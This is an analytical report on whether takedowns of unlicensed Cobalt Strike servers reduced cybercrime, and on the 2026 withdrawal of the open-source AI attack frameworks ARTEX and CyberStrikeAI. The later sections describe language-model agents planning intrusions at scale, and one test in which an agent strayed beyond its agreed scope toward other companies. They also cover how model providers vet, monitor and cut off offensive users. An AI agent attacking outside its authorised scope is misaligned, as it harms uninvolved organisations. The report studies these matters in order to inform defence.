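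Censys has no equivalent figure from before the court order, so we can't tell from its study whether takedowns shortened these lifetimes. It also compared Cobalt Strike with Viper, another attack tool, whose servers lasted a median of 18.5 days. Fast takedowns could explain the difference, since Fortra's campaign did not target Viper. Another possible reason, which Censys suggested, is that Cobalt Strike is better known and more common, so people use it in more varied ways.

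### What other companies counted

Recorded Future's numbers are the hardest to reconcile with Fortra's. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malware Takedowns Show Progress, But Fight Against Cybercrime Not Over*, Recorded Future detected 36,022 malicious servers of all kinds in 2023, up from 17,233 in 2022, and Cobalt Strike remained the leading offensive tool despite the court action. Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) records a 65% rise in its detections of Cobalt Strike servers in 2024, the year of Operation Morpheus.

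The two companies were probably counting different things. If they were counting the same thing, unlicensed copies would have had to fall by almost 90% in the first year of the campaign to rise by 65% in the second and still end 80% down overall. Nobody reported a fall that large. Recorded Future's total includes servers that belong to lawful testers. It also seems to cover the whole year, so a gang that lost a server and rented another would appear twice.

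Recorded Future had also improved its detection methods, which partly explains why its count of all confirmed command-and-control servers doubled in 2024. Cobalt Strike detections grew more slowly than that total and, according to the company's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), fell slightly in 2025. The company warns that comparisons between years are imperfect because it keeps adding new ways to detect servers.

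Spamhaus, which took part in Operation Morpheus, tries to count only servers that criminals use. Its *Botnet Threat Update Q1 2023* (2023) named Cobalt Strike as one of the reasons for a 23% rise in such servers during the quarter that ended with the court order. Its *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2024* (2024) reported that misuse of Cobalt Strike had fallen by 41%. The court order might explain much of that fall, but the Morpheus takedowns can't, because they took place in the last week of the half-year.

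The largest drop came later, when Spamhaus' count of Cobalt Strike servers fell 68%, from 3,451 in the second half of 2025 to 1,110 in the first half of 2026 (*Botnet Threat Update Jan*, 2026). It was the steepest decline since Spamhaus began tracking the tool. Spamhaus left open whether disruption, a change in criminals' tactics, or both had caused it.

Bridewell, a British security company, also reported a decline, though its figures are inconsistent. In one part of its *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), the number of Cobalt Strike servers falls by at least a third, from more than 6,000 in 2024 to 3,944 in 2025. Another part gives more than 6,000 for 2025 as well, which would mean little or no decline.

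Another possible explanation for the drop in 2026 is that Chinese companies were hosting fewer control servers. In 2025, 42% of the Cobalt Strike servers Bridewell found were in China, most of them at Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. In the first half of 2026, Spamhaus found 61% fewer new control servers of all kinds at Alibaba than in the previous six months, and 66% fewer at Tencent. The combined decrease at the two companies was 1,491 servers, while the total for Cobalt Strike fell by 2,341.

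Spamhaus did not break down each host's servers by tool, so the overlap is unknown. If Chinese cloud companies had started to check their customers more carefully, the number of Cobalt Strike servers would have fallen more than the number for most tools. The New York court had no power over those companies, and no Chinese police force was among the announced partners in Morpheus. Western notices may have influenced the companies, but they could also have acted for their own reasons.

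Counts of addresses can also mislead because one machine can use many addresses. Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* describes hundreds of apparent new servers in December 2025. On one network, the number rose from one at the start of the month to 407 on the 15th, then fell to none a week later. Censys concluded that probably only three or four physical servers were behind all those addresses. An analyst who counted each address as a separate server would have mistaken these changes for a surge in crime followed by a large success against it.

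The campaign did not eliminate unlicensed copies. In April 2025, Censys found several widely shared watermarks, including 987654321, on more than 100 machines each. Such watermarks usually come from cracking or tampering. Recorded Future (2026) still listed Beacon among the malware most often associated with what intruders did after exploiting a software flaw in the first half of 2026, when Spamhaus recorded its steepest fall.

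### A decline that began before the court order

Mandiant's figures avoid many of these problems because its investigators work inside the networks of attacked organisations. They don't need to find a server on the internet or guess how many machines use an address. In 2021 they found Beacon in 28% of their cases. By 2025 the share was 2%, and Beacon, which had been the malware they saw most often for five years, had dropped to fourth place.

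This fall is larger than the one Fortra reported, and the company reporting it has no obvious stake in the campaign. But the share had already dropped from 28% to 15% in 2022, before the court order of March 2023. The last column below shows what the share would have been if it had kept falling by 46% a year.

| Year | Share of Mandiant's cases with Beacon | Share if the 2022 rate of decline had continued |
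|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24% | |
| 2021 | 28% | |
| 2022 | 15% | |
| 2023 | 10% | 8% |
| 2024 | 5% | 4% |
| 2025 | 2% | 2% |

The actual shares are almost the same as the projected ones, so the table shows no clear effect from the campaign against Cobalt Strike that began in 2023. The fall since then is not enough to show that the takedowns worked. They may still have worked, because one year is a weak basis for a projection and the decline might have slowed or reversed without them.

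Something else was clearly reducing Beacon's share in 2022. Security products had probably become better at recognising it over the years. Conti, one of its heaviest users, also broke up before the court case. Intruders may also not need Beacon if they misuse legitimate tools and functions already present in the victim's systems. Mandiant observes that both criminals and spies do this because it gives defenders fewer chances to notice them.

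The mix of cases Mandiant investigates has also changed. The malware it saw most often in 2025 came from a single data-theft campaign against users of Oracle business software. It also investigated North Koreans who had obtained remote IT jobs under false identities and had little use for an implant because their employers gave them access. As cases like these become more common, Beacon's share can fall even if the number of attacks with Beacon stays the same.

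### Moving to other tools

Displacement happens when offenders move to another tool because someone has made their usual one harder to use. It would explain how Cobalt Strike could become rare without much benefit to victims.

Suppose, in another invented example, that takedowns cut the number of servers running Cobalt Strike from 1,000 to 200, an 80% fall. Over the same period, criminals set up 600 servers with other tools. The total is now 800, so the net fall is only 20%. Spamhaus has published real figures that show a similar result. The 2025 figures in the table come from Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jul*. Havoc is another free attack tool.

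| Servers found by Spamhaus | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jul–Dec 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt Strike | 4,107 | 3,451 | 1,110 | −73% |
| Sliver | 1,177 | 1,904 | 3,008 | +156% |
| Havoc | 458 | 515 | 357 | −22% |
| All three | 5,742 | 5,870 | 4,475 | −22% |

Cobalt Strike lost 2,997 servers in a year, while Sliver gained 1,831, equal to 61% of that loss. Sliver is now the most common of all the programs Spamhaus tracks. In the second half of 2025, the three tools together had slightly more servers than before, even though Cobalt Strike was already declining.

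The timing suggests that the takedowns contributed to criminals' move to rival tools. Recorded Future (2022) had expected Sliver, Mythic and two other frameworks to spread in 2021, before the takedowns began, but saw "minimal adoption" and a continued reliance on Cobalt Strike. In 2024 its detections of Sliver and Brute Ratel, a commercial rival, rose significantly. Recorded Future gave three likely reasons: anyone can download Sliver, criminals had cracked and shared Brute Ratel, and defenders had been concentrating on Cobalt Strike. Only the last reason relates to the takedowns, and it would also cover ordinary improvements in detection.

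Bridewell's numbers give much less support to the idea of a mass move to Sliver. Sliver's share of the attack-tool servers Bridewell tracked rose from about 15% in 2024 to 23% in 2025, mostly because the total shrank from more than 15,000 servers to 10,272. Sliver itself grew only from roughly 2,250 servers to 2,381, while Cobalt Strike lost at least 2,000. Brute Ratel appears to have fallen by about half, from around 600 to 315. If these counts are right, the criminals who gave up Cobalt Strike in 2025 mostly did not move to its two best-known rivals.

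Criminals may have gone to newer tools instead. Bridewell started looking for one called AdaptixC2 during 2025, and from October to December it found more AdaptixC2 servers each month than Havoc or Brute Ratel servers. Bridewell also saw the ransomware gang Black Basta using both AdaptixC2 and Brute Ratel, so some gangs evidently keep more than one tool available. In Recorded Future's ranking for 2025, Mythic held its position, but RedGuard took fifth place from Sliver, with about 5% of the servers. Supershell grew from under 0.5% to more than 2%. A gang could also replace Cobalt Strike with an AI attack framework.

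Criminals could also replace Cobalt Strike with something other than a security testing tool. Spamhaus also tracks remote access trojans, programs that give an attacker control of someone else's computer and rarely have a lawful purpose. In the second half of 2025, the two most common, AsyncRAT and Remcos, gained more than 1,400 servers between them, over twice as many as Cobalt Strike lost. But both declined in early 2026, when Cobalt Strike fell most steeply, so criminals did not switch to them then. Attackers who rely on the victim's own software may have no server that a scanner would recognise, and every count in this section would miss them.

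All these figures describe tools rather than their users, so they cannot show whether the takedowns displaced criminals to other tools. Sliver's growth could come from former Cobalt Strike users, from newcomers who never used Cobalt Strike, or from lawful testers whom Spamhaus mistook for criminals. Telling these groups apart would require following the same offenders over several years.

### How much the campaign achieved

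Supporters of the campaign can accept that many criminals changed tools but argue that switching hurt them. Recorded Future attributes Cobalt Strike's popularity to its ease of use, its flexibility, the difficulty of detecting and removing it, and how many attackers already know it. A gang that switches to another tool loses at least that familiarity, so it has to rewrite its manuals, retrain its staff and accept more mistakes in the meantime.

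The gangs that kept Cobalt Strike also have higher costs. In the invented example, they would need four times as many new servers to keep 200 online. A takedown can also cut an operator off from machines that took days to reach. Erdman told The Record that every server or domain the campaign removes "interrupts potential attacks across the globe". This is plausible for slow attacks. In the attack on Ireland's health service, antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike more than six weeks before the ransomware ran. If scanners had found the team server and a host had removed it within two weeks, the attackers would have lost at least one route into the health service when they had barely started to spread.

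Sinkholes also make it possible to warn victims, which helps them even if the criminals immediately rent a new server. Even partial displacement can be disappointing, but a campaign can be worthwhile despite it. A 22% net fall over a year would be a respectable result for a crime that closes hospitals, provided the takedowns caused it.

Critics can point out that neither action led to announced arrests, so the people who ran the servers could start again. In 2025 Mandiant found some form of extortion in 23% of its cases, and Beacon in only 2%. Even if every Beacon case involved extortion, more than nine in ten extortion cases did not involve Beacon. Mandiant most often saw the Akira gang's ransomware, whose code partly overlaps with Conti's.

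The record of similar operations is mixed. Recorded Future wrote that police actions in 2024 often had only a temporary effect. In May 2025, Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit and several police agencies moved against LummaC2, a program that steals passwords. LummaC2 still had the largest share of password-stealer servers in Recorded Future's data for that year, at more than 35%, though some of those servers dated from before the operation. Its operators had moved to hosting companies that tolerate crime. Bridewell called the pattern among password stealers "rotation rather than eradication", because one program usually grew when another declined.

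The critics have better evidence on ransomware as a whole, which survived the decline of Cobalt Strike. The supporters reasonably argue that individual attacks failed or took longer, but they have published almost no data that would let anyone count those attacks. The takedowns probably made Cobalt Strike less attractive to criminals and sped up a decline that was already under way, but it has not been shown that they substantially reduced the number of victims.

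### The data that would decide it

Fortra could resolve part of the dispute by publishing monthly counts from 2021 onward that separate new unlicensed servers from those still online. A fall in both would mean criminals were making fewer attempts to use Cobalt Strike, while a fall only in servers still online would mean takedowns had become faster but criminals had not given up. Counts going back to 2021 would also show whether the decline sped up after the court order or merely continued, as it did in Mandiant's cases.

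Companies that have scanned the internet for years could check the trend without Fortra's customer records by counting the servers that carried an obviously fake watermark each month. They would miss cracked copies with plausible watermarks and would have to allow for criminals getting better at hiding. But a fall of about 80% in the fakes would make Fortra's figure much easier to believe, especially if other tools on the same hosts did not decline as much.

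Incident responders would have to publish which tools each gang used before and after it lost its servers to measure displacement. Mandiant and its competitors already track hundreds of groups, so they may have much of this information. A table of the tools used by 50 gangs would be more useful than another count of 10,000 addresses, because it would show whether Sliver's new users had abandoned Cobalt Strike or never used it.

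The effect on victims matters most and is the hardest to measure. Police and companies could start with the Morpheus takedowns, in which hosts removed 593 of 690 addresses within the week. They could identify the organisations whose machines had been contacting the removed addresses, count how many were hit by ransomware in the next three months, and do the same for the 97 addresses that stayed up. If takedowns protect victims, a far smaller share of the first group should have been hit. The comparison could be biased, because the most serious criminals may choose hosts that ignore complaints, but investigators could reduce this bias by comparing organisations of similar size that had been infected for about the same time.

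## What happened when AI attack frameworks were withdrawn in 2026

Fortra owned the code it was trying to control, kept records of its customers and found partners willing to work on the problem for years. The developers of ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, two AI attack frameworks, had published their code for anyone to copy. After attackers used the frameworks around the world in 2026, the owners withdrew ARTEX in October and CyberStrikeAI in November. Copies of both stayed available, and the number of ARTEX installations on the internet kept rising.

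### How the agents divide the work

A person using Cobalt Strike decides on each step of an intrusion and sends Beacon the order. With an AI attack framework, the user describes a goal in ordinary language and leaves most of the steps to agents, which are language models that can run other programs and act on the results. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) describes a planner that divides the goal into steps, runs the tools for each step, reads the results and chooses what to do next. The planner can do this against many targets at once.

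ARTEX creates agents for different jobs, from studying a target's systems to stealing its data, according to Cox's *'The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere'* (2026). One agent might find a forgotten login page for suppliers. The planner could then have another agent look for a way past the login and a third work out what a supplier's account can reach. A human intruder with 50 targets might never get round to that page. The FBI thinks ARTEX is particularly good at finding such neglected systems, according to the bureau's alert of 13 November, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026).

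ARTEX has no language model of its own. The user connects an external one, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Cheap DeepSeek models were the most common on the attackers' installations that investigators examined. In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and oversaw the runs.

The operator controls ARTEX through a web console. The framework runs on the operator's own server, so unlike Beacon, it puts no program of its own on the victim's machine for antivirus software to find. Attackers can still add an implant. The Russian security company Kaspersky described a campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America in which intruders used CyberStrikeAI with an implant and then took over entire networks.

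### What lawful testers gain and risk

Security teams use the same frameworks to find weaknesses and fix them. CISA's red team spent three months testing one infrastructure operator in 2022, and few organisations can afford that often. Software that does much of the same work could test a network every week. The FBI's public warning of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), notes that traditional penetration tests happen periodically and measure resistance to attackers who work at human speed, and suggests adding automated tests.

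These tests can break the rules of an engagement without anyone intending it. Joensen (2026), in *ARTEX, go hack yourself*, describes trying ARTEX on the domain of his own Danish security firm. It quickly considered similar companies outside the agreed scope. The same problem can arise in client work when an old DNS record points the client's web address to a server that now belongs to somebody else. A human tester might notice the unfamiliar company name and stop, but an agent that carries on is attacking a stranger, even though the tester has a valid contract with the client.

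That makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the tool is being used with permission. A company that detects ARTEX in its logs could be looking at a criminal, its own testers, or another company's testers who have strayed outside their agreed targets. It can't rely on the traffic to tell them apart, because the FBI warns that attackers may label theirs with reassuring words such as "authorized".

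### Faster attacks, familiar techniques

On 30 November 2026 CISA issued an alert about what it calls "agentic offensive frameworks". CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) names five: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI. The agency found that they change neither the techniques attackers use nor the vulnerabilities they target. Attackers gain speed and scale, so they can go after more organisations and try more routes into each one. (CISA and the FBI both refer to the agents as "super intelligence", but they mean the kind of language-model agent described above.)

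CISA said it had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. It gave no total and did not separate attempts from successful break-ins. A spokesperson declined to tell The Record how many federal agencies the attacks had affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). The alert is therefore good evidence that attackers use these tools against American institutions, but it does not show how often they succeed.

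Microsoft found that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX after compromising ConnectWise, a company that supplies software to IT providers. The agents tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 customers. In several attacks, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the organisation.

The security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to an October campaign by another China-based group, Vapor Panda, against more than 200 organisations. The attackers planted malware at nine of them, fewer than one in 20. A low success rate matters less to an attacker who can try 200 organisations with little extra effort.

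Some reports go further than CISA's finding. According to Greig, Amazon said that Chinese hackers breaking into Asian universities had allegedly used Cairn to find a previously unknown vulnerability. If so, at least one framework has changed which weaknesses attackers can target. Italy's national response team also said that agents had combined minor flaws into complex attacks and written malicious code during an intrusion. Skilled people can do both, so this is compatible with CISA's view that the techniques are old.

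CISA's finding means that familiar precautions, such as prompt updates and multifactor authentication, still work. But attacks could become more common. Intrusions used to require skilled people, whose time was limited. The gang that attacked Ireland's health service did nothing significant there for five weeks after getting in, perhaps because it was busy elsewhere. A gang with agents to do the work would have less reason to delay.

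### ARTEX, from release to removal

A developer who writes in Chinese under the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The FBI dates the release to July 2026, while *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) puts it in August. Its stated purpose was authorised testing within an agreed scope. Within ten weeks, an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 GitHub users had given it a star, the site's equivalent of a bookmark.

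Attackers were using it by August at the latest. The FBI's November alert mentions campaigns against banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and chip makers, among others. In South Korea, attackers seeking money stole some 67,000 people's personal information from financial institutions.

On 8 October, Autumn-27 posted a statement on GitHub and took the code down. The developer denied any connection with the attacks, called them "entirely counter to my original intent", and said that ARTEX would become closed source. By then, attackers had been using the tool for at least two months. Microsoft published its account of the ConnectWise attacks on 21 October, so the removal came before much of the publicity.

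An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day. By 24 November, users had forked it (copied it to their own accounts) more than 6,900 times, and it had almost 18,500 stars, roughly ten times the FBI's estimate for the original. In November, Cox spoke to several people who were offering ARTEX to anyone who wanted it. The FBI lists archived copies and ARTEX PRO as further sources. It isn't clear who is behind ARTEX PRO. The FBI calls it a commercial version, but The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) lists the name among renamed forks.

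### Why the counts of ARTEX consoles differ

Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, reported that the scanning company Censys had counted 1,465 hosts with exposed copies on 4 November. Censys estimated that these hosts represented about 815 distinct deployments. The difference suggests that one installation can often be reached at more than one address. Censys had found a similar pattern in December 2025, when a few Cobalt Strike machines were behind hundreds of addresses.

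A much larger figure, 8,427 consoles, has appeared in several places but comes from one count by the security company Intezer. Intezer searched data from Validin, a company that crawls the internet, and counted every address at which an ARTEX console was visible at any time from 1 June to 24 November. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after Autumn-27 removed the code. The Hacker News gave the total in its story on the FBI's December warning and linked to its own article from the day before, which relied on Intezer.

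Shadowserver has also started scanning daily for 15 frameworks, including ARTEX. Its *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) reports around 4,200 exposed installations on 23 November. On most days, ARTEX accounted for about 70% of exposed installations, a share equal to roughly 2,900 of the 4,200.

| Source of the count | What it counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | Hosts with an exposed copy of ARTEX | 4 November | 1,465 |
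| Censys | Distinct ARTEX deployments | 4 November | About 815 |
| Intezer | Addresses that ever showed an ARTEX console | 1 June–24 November | 8,427 |
| Intezer | ARTEX consoles online in the final week | To 24 November | About 4,200 |
| Shadowserver | Exposed installations of 15 frameworks | 23 November | About 4,200 |

The two companies could both be right, because Censys counted the consoles online on a single day, while Intezer added up all those it had seen over almost six months, including many that had since disappeared. After the removal, Intezer saw between 900 and 1,300 new consoles a week. At that rate, its running total would have been between 4,300 and 5,900 by 4 November, three or four times as many as Censys saw that day. Intezer also counted a console twice if it moved to a new address.

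Intezer and Shadowserver both reported a figure of 4,200 by coincidence. Intezer counted ARTEX alone over a week, while Shadowserver counted 15 frameworks on a single day. Daily figures can also jump for no obvious reason. Shadowserver's total rose by about 500 from 22 to 23 November, mostly because the count for one framework, PentestCode, tripled to more than 600. That increase could have come from hundreds of new users or from one person starting many machines.

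None of these figures measures the number of attackers. Researchers run ARTEX to study it, red teams run it for clients, and some people presumably install it out of curiosity and never attack anyone. One gang can also operate dozens of consoles. But scanners can't detect a console behind a firewall, and the FBI thinks the true number of installations is probably much higher than the number exposed.

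The evidence on how many operators are hostile is thin. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reported that at least a tenth of the hosts Censys found were also running other malicious tools. This is only suggestive, because researchers and red teams often keep such tools on the same machine. Shadowserver's decoy computers provide more direct evidence, because their owner has not hired anyone to attack them. From 9 to 23 November, more than 80 addresses running AI attack frameworks sent traffic to the decoys, about 2% of the number exposed on a typical day. This figure is a minimum, because most attackers have no reason to visit a decoy and many will hide their server's address when they attack.

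### Did the removal make things worse?

The Hacker News wrote that the removal was meant to slow ARTEX down and that "the opposite happened". Removing the code clearly did not stop people from installing it. The evidence that the removal sped up its spread is weaker, because ARTEX was already spreading quickly before 8 October, according to Intezer's numbers.

Intezer saw fewer than ten new consoles a week in August, and 831 in total before the removal. Even if July was as busy as August, around 750 of those must have appeared between the start of September and 8 October. That is about 140 a week, at least 14 times the August rate. The rate then rose roughly eightfold, to about 1,100 a week. Extending the September trend would have suggested a large rise in October whether or not the code stayed up.

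Publicity may also explain some of the rise. Microsoft, CrowdStrike and the FBI all published warnings after the removal, so more people learned that the tool existed and worked. Defenders installed it to study it. The English translation made it available to people who could not use the Chinese version, but only about 19% of the consoles with a readable title were in English, against 80% in Chinese. Most of the new consoles therefore ran a Chinese-language build, and many of the translation's 6,900 forks may never have been run.

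Judging the removal's effect would require knowing how many consoles there would have been without it. The forks might provide the best evidence. If nearly all the new consoles ran code that Autumn-27 had published before 8 October, the removal did little more than make people download it from another page. If many ran versions with features that other programmers had added since, the author had lost control of ARTEX's development as well as its distribution.

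Intezer found that the median ARTEX console stayed reachable for eight days. Censys found a median of five days for Cobalt Strike servers in April 2025, after two years of takedowns. There had been no comparable campaign against ARTEX servers, so a short life does not by itself show that someone is taking servers down. However, Intezer's median is too low, because about half of the consoles it counted were still online in the final week and it could not know how much longer they would last.

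### CyberStrikeAI and its new owner

ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026 and announced at the end of November that it was discontinuing the open-source version because of abuse. The project had more than 1,300 forks and 7,400 stars before its removal, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (2026). Independent forks remained accessible afterwards.

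The project's front page had carried a notice that people should use the framework only on systems they owned or had explicit permission to test. Unlike Fortra, ThreatBook had no list of users and no licences to revoke. It could remove its own copy and warn people about the others, and it did both.

ThreatBook warned that users should question whether forks are safe and reliable. While the official project existed, lawful testers had an obvious place to get the code and its fixes. Now they must choose among copies by strangers, any of whom could have added a back door to a program that testers run against their clients' networks. Criminals who use the forks face the same danger.

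It is too early to measure the effect. Shadowserver was finding around 500 exposed installations of CyberStrikeAI in the week before ThreatBook's announcement, which could serve as a baseline. However, a fall from that number would not necessarily be due to the withdrawal. The count for PentAGI, another framework on CISA's list, dropped from more than 400 on 17 November to fewer than 200 within a week, while its code was still openly available.

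The problem is older than ARTEX, since The Hacker News was already covering attackers' use of HexStrike in September 2025. CISA names HexStrike among its five examples, but it is not one of the 15 frameworks Shadowserver scans for. Shadowserver's total can therefore fall when attackers switch to HexStrike, just as the counts of Cobalt Strike servers could fall when criminals moved to Sliver.

### Cobalt Strike and ARTEX compared

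| | Cobalt Strike | ARTEX |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Fortra, a company with staff and lawyers | A developer known as Autumn-27, who has withdrawn the public version |
| Licence | Commercial, for approved customers | Open source |
| Copyright claim against copiers | Strong, because every unlicensed copy infringes | Generally none against people who follow the licence |
| Buyer checks | Identity, purpose and export lists | None for the public version |
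| Detectable servers | Yes, and a watermark can help to separate licensed from unlicensed ones | Yes, but nothing separates lawful from criminal ones |
| Dependence on an outside model | None | Needs one to plan and act, but the user can choose which |

The licence makes the biggest difference to a takedown. The copyright claim that Microsoft and Fortra took to court would generally fail against copies of ARTEX, because its open-source licence lets anyone copy, change and run the program. The owner can stop publishing it, but usually can't withdraw the licence from people who already have the code, or stop them from passing it on under the same terms.

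ThreatBook is in the same position even though it paid for CyberStrikeAI. It presumably acquired the copyright, but subject to the permissions the earlier owner had given. Autumn-27 can make future versions of ARTEX closed source, check who buys them and sue people who pirate them. None of that would affect the version people copied between July and October, which was good enough for the attacks on ConnectWise's customers.

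A narrow copyright claim may remain. Open-source licences often require anyone who copies the code to keep the author's name and the licence text with it. In 2008 an American appeals court ruled, in a dispute over model-railway software, that breaking such conditions can infringe copyright. Someone who renamed ARTEX and deleted the notices might therefore be liable. But only the copyright owner could bring the claim, and a copier could usually remedy the breach by restoring the notices, which would not protect a hospital under attack.

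ARTEX depends on an outside model, which is a weakness Cobalt Strike doesn't have. If the model's provider notices an intrusion, it can close the operator's account, but the operator can then connect a different model.

### Which takedown steps can be repeated

Finding the servers is the easiest part to repeat. Every build of ARTEX shows the same small icon on its console page, even when someone has translated or renamed the software, and about three-quarters of the exposed consoles also used the default port. Shadowserver already includes AI attack frameworks in its free daily reports to network owners. Finding servers will probably get harder as skilled operators change the defaults, which they also did with Cobalt Strike.

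Verification is much harder to repeat. An ARTEX console has no equivalent of Beacon's watermark, and no company has a list of lawful users. Investigators therefore need evidence of what each operator has done, such as a victim's logs, traffic to a decoy or stolen files on the server. They can gather this for dozens of servers but could hardly do so for thousands.

Hosting companies can still act on an abuse notice, because their contracts forbid crime whatever software the criminal uses. A good notice would describe the attack and give its date and time. A notice that mentions only an ARTEX console would be hard for the host to act on, since the customer may be a researcher or a red team and there is no vendor to confirm it.

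Domain seizures would sometimes work. When attackers use ARTEX and then plant malware, as they did at Vapor Panda's nine victims, investigators can redirect the malware's domains to a sinkhole, as Microsoft did with Beacon's. But the FBI says attackers increasingly avoid malware and instead hijack service accounts, which are logins that programs use to reach one another. When attackers use a stolen login, there is no criminal domain for a court to seize.

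Police could in principle repeat such operations, which would matter more if there were no copyright owner to go to court. But Operation Morpheus depended on partners sharing information for almost three years, and ARTEX reached more than 8,000 consoles about four months after its release.

Blocklists have the shortest useful life. In December, the FBI published a warning that listed about a hundred addresses and asked readers to treat them as a record of where attackers had been. It advised organisations to investigate each address before blocking it, because a cloud company may since have given it to a harmless customer. Given the median of eight days, many consoles will have left their addresses before a warning is published. The Hacker News reported that the security company ReversingLabs also saw agents replace blocked addresses within minutes.

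Rechecking an address just before sending a notice is less reliable for AI attack frameworks than for Cobalt Strike, because there is no watermark to compare. A console at the same address might belong to a new customer of the host who uses the same free program, so investigators would also need the host's rental records.

Some ARTEX intrusions reached privileged access in under three hours, so even a perfect notice would come too late for those victims. A takedown may still protect the attacker's next target. To protect the current victim, the FBI advises organisations to automatically revoke stolen logins and isolate affected machines, and to have staff review those decisions afterwards.

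## Controlling access to the AI models behind an attack

ARTEX cannot plan an intrusion without a language model. If the model is hosted on its provider's computers, every request the framework makes to it goes through the provider. Fortra has no such view of how people use Cobalt Strike.

Suppose an attacker uses an AI attack framework against a company's supplier portal. The framework sends the model its goal and then the result of each step, so the model's provider receives the target's name, what the tools found there and what the attacker wants to try next. The provider can refuse a request, keep a record for investigators or close the account. Closing the account stops the attack at least until the attacker connects another model.

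Like others in this field, the provider can't tell from a request to test a login page whether the page's owner agreed to the test. It would lose honest testers by refusing all such requests and help criminals by allowing them all. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic turned to vetted access, in which the provider checks users' identity and purpose before giving them a capability.

### Who gets access, and to what

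Anthropic and OpenAI at first had very different access policies. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, warning that it was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for a wide release. OpenAI was adding tiers to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, giving more powerful tools to users who passed stricter checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic announced plans to widen its own programme. By October it was accepting individual researchers for defensive work with a later Mythos model.

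The programmes now look much alike. Neither requires approval for everyday work such as reviewing one's own code. Approved users get fewer refusals on riskier work, and OpenAI also offers some of them models specialised for security.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive tier | Daybreak Blue: malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Defense Access: much the same work |
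| Who can apply for it | Individuals and organisations | Individuals and organisations |
| Offensive tier | Daybreak Red: penetration testing, red teaming, controlled vulnerability research | Red Team Access: penetration testing, red teaming, writing exploits |
| Who can apply for it | Organisations | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Most restricted access | GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that needs separate approval | Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids, with up to 25 users |

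To use Daybreak Blue, an individual must be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key, a small device that thieves cannot copy as they can a password. OpenAI asks organisations about their security expertise and planned work, and a large contract does not guarantee approval.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has more detailed requirements. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and attests that it takes certain security precautions. For Red Team Access, these include background checks on staff, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. An in-house red team also has to name its leader, provide evidence of its work, and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.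 Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier with the US government.

Approved users still face limits. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier. OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, for users who have only Daybreak Blue. Users of either tier must also turn on the reduced safeguards, so a company can apply them only to its security staff.

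### What the companies watch, and how they withdraw access

Anthropic generally requires participants in the programme to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse, and its staff review warnings from automated filters. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock does not yet support that human review, so Anthropic accepts Bedrock customers only if they already have an exemption from data retention. Anthropic does not keep requests from exempt organisations, so it has less to examine if something goes wrong.

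OpenAI says less publicly about monitoring. Its pages state that approval does not by itself entitle a customer to zero data retention, and that filters can still block a request or send it to a different model. Organisations that want to use GPT-6 Cyber without data retention must set up OpenAI's "Private Safety Processing".

Both companies can withdraw access quickly. Anthropic may restrict or end it at its sole discretion when it sees a breach of its policies. Under OpenAI's contract for organisations, a false statement on the application is a material breach, customers may not share their logins, and OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. Customers must report suspected unauthorised use at once. OpenAI acknowledges on its application page that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

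Individuals can also lose Daybreak access by turning off the required account protections. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting page, they must then fix the problem and verify their identity again, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI also removed some people's access after finding a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply. Support staff cannot overrule a verification decision or explain the checks behind it, so an honest researcher who fails may never learn why.

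### How this differs from a Cobalt Strike licence

| Step | Cobalt Strike licence | Vetted access to a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Before approval | Fortra checks identity, purpose and export lists | The provider checks identity and purpose, and often the applicant's own security |
| Delivery | The customer receives a working copy | The customer receives permission to send requests |
| During use | Fortra sees almost nothing | The provider can refuse requests and, unless exempt, keep them |
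| Suspected misuse | Investigators need a watermark or evidence from a victim | The provider can look at what the account asked for |
| Withdrawal | Updates stop, but an installed copy runs until its file expires | The account stops working |
| Theft | A stolen copy can run out of Fortra's reach | A stolen login works until somebody notices |

A hosted model's biggest advantage over licensed software is that the provider can withdraw access more effectively. The customer never has a copy that could keep running, as installed copies of Cobalt Strike did after Fortra's mass revocation.

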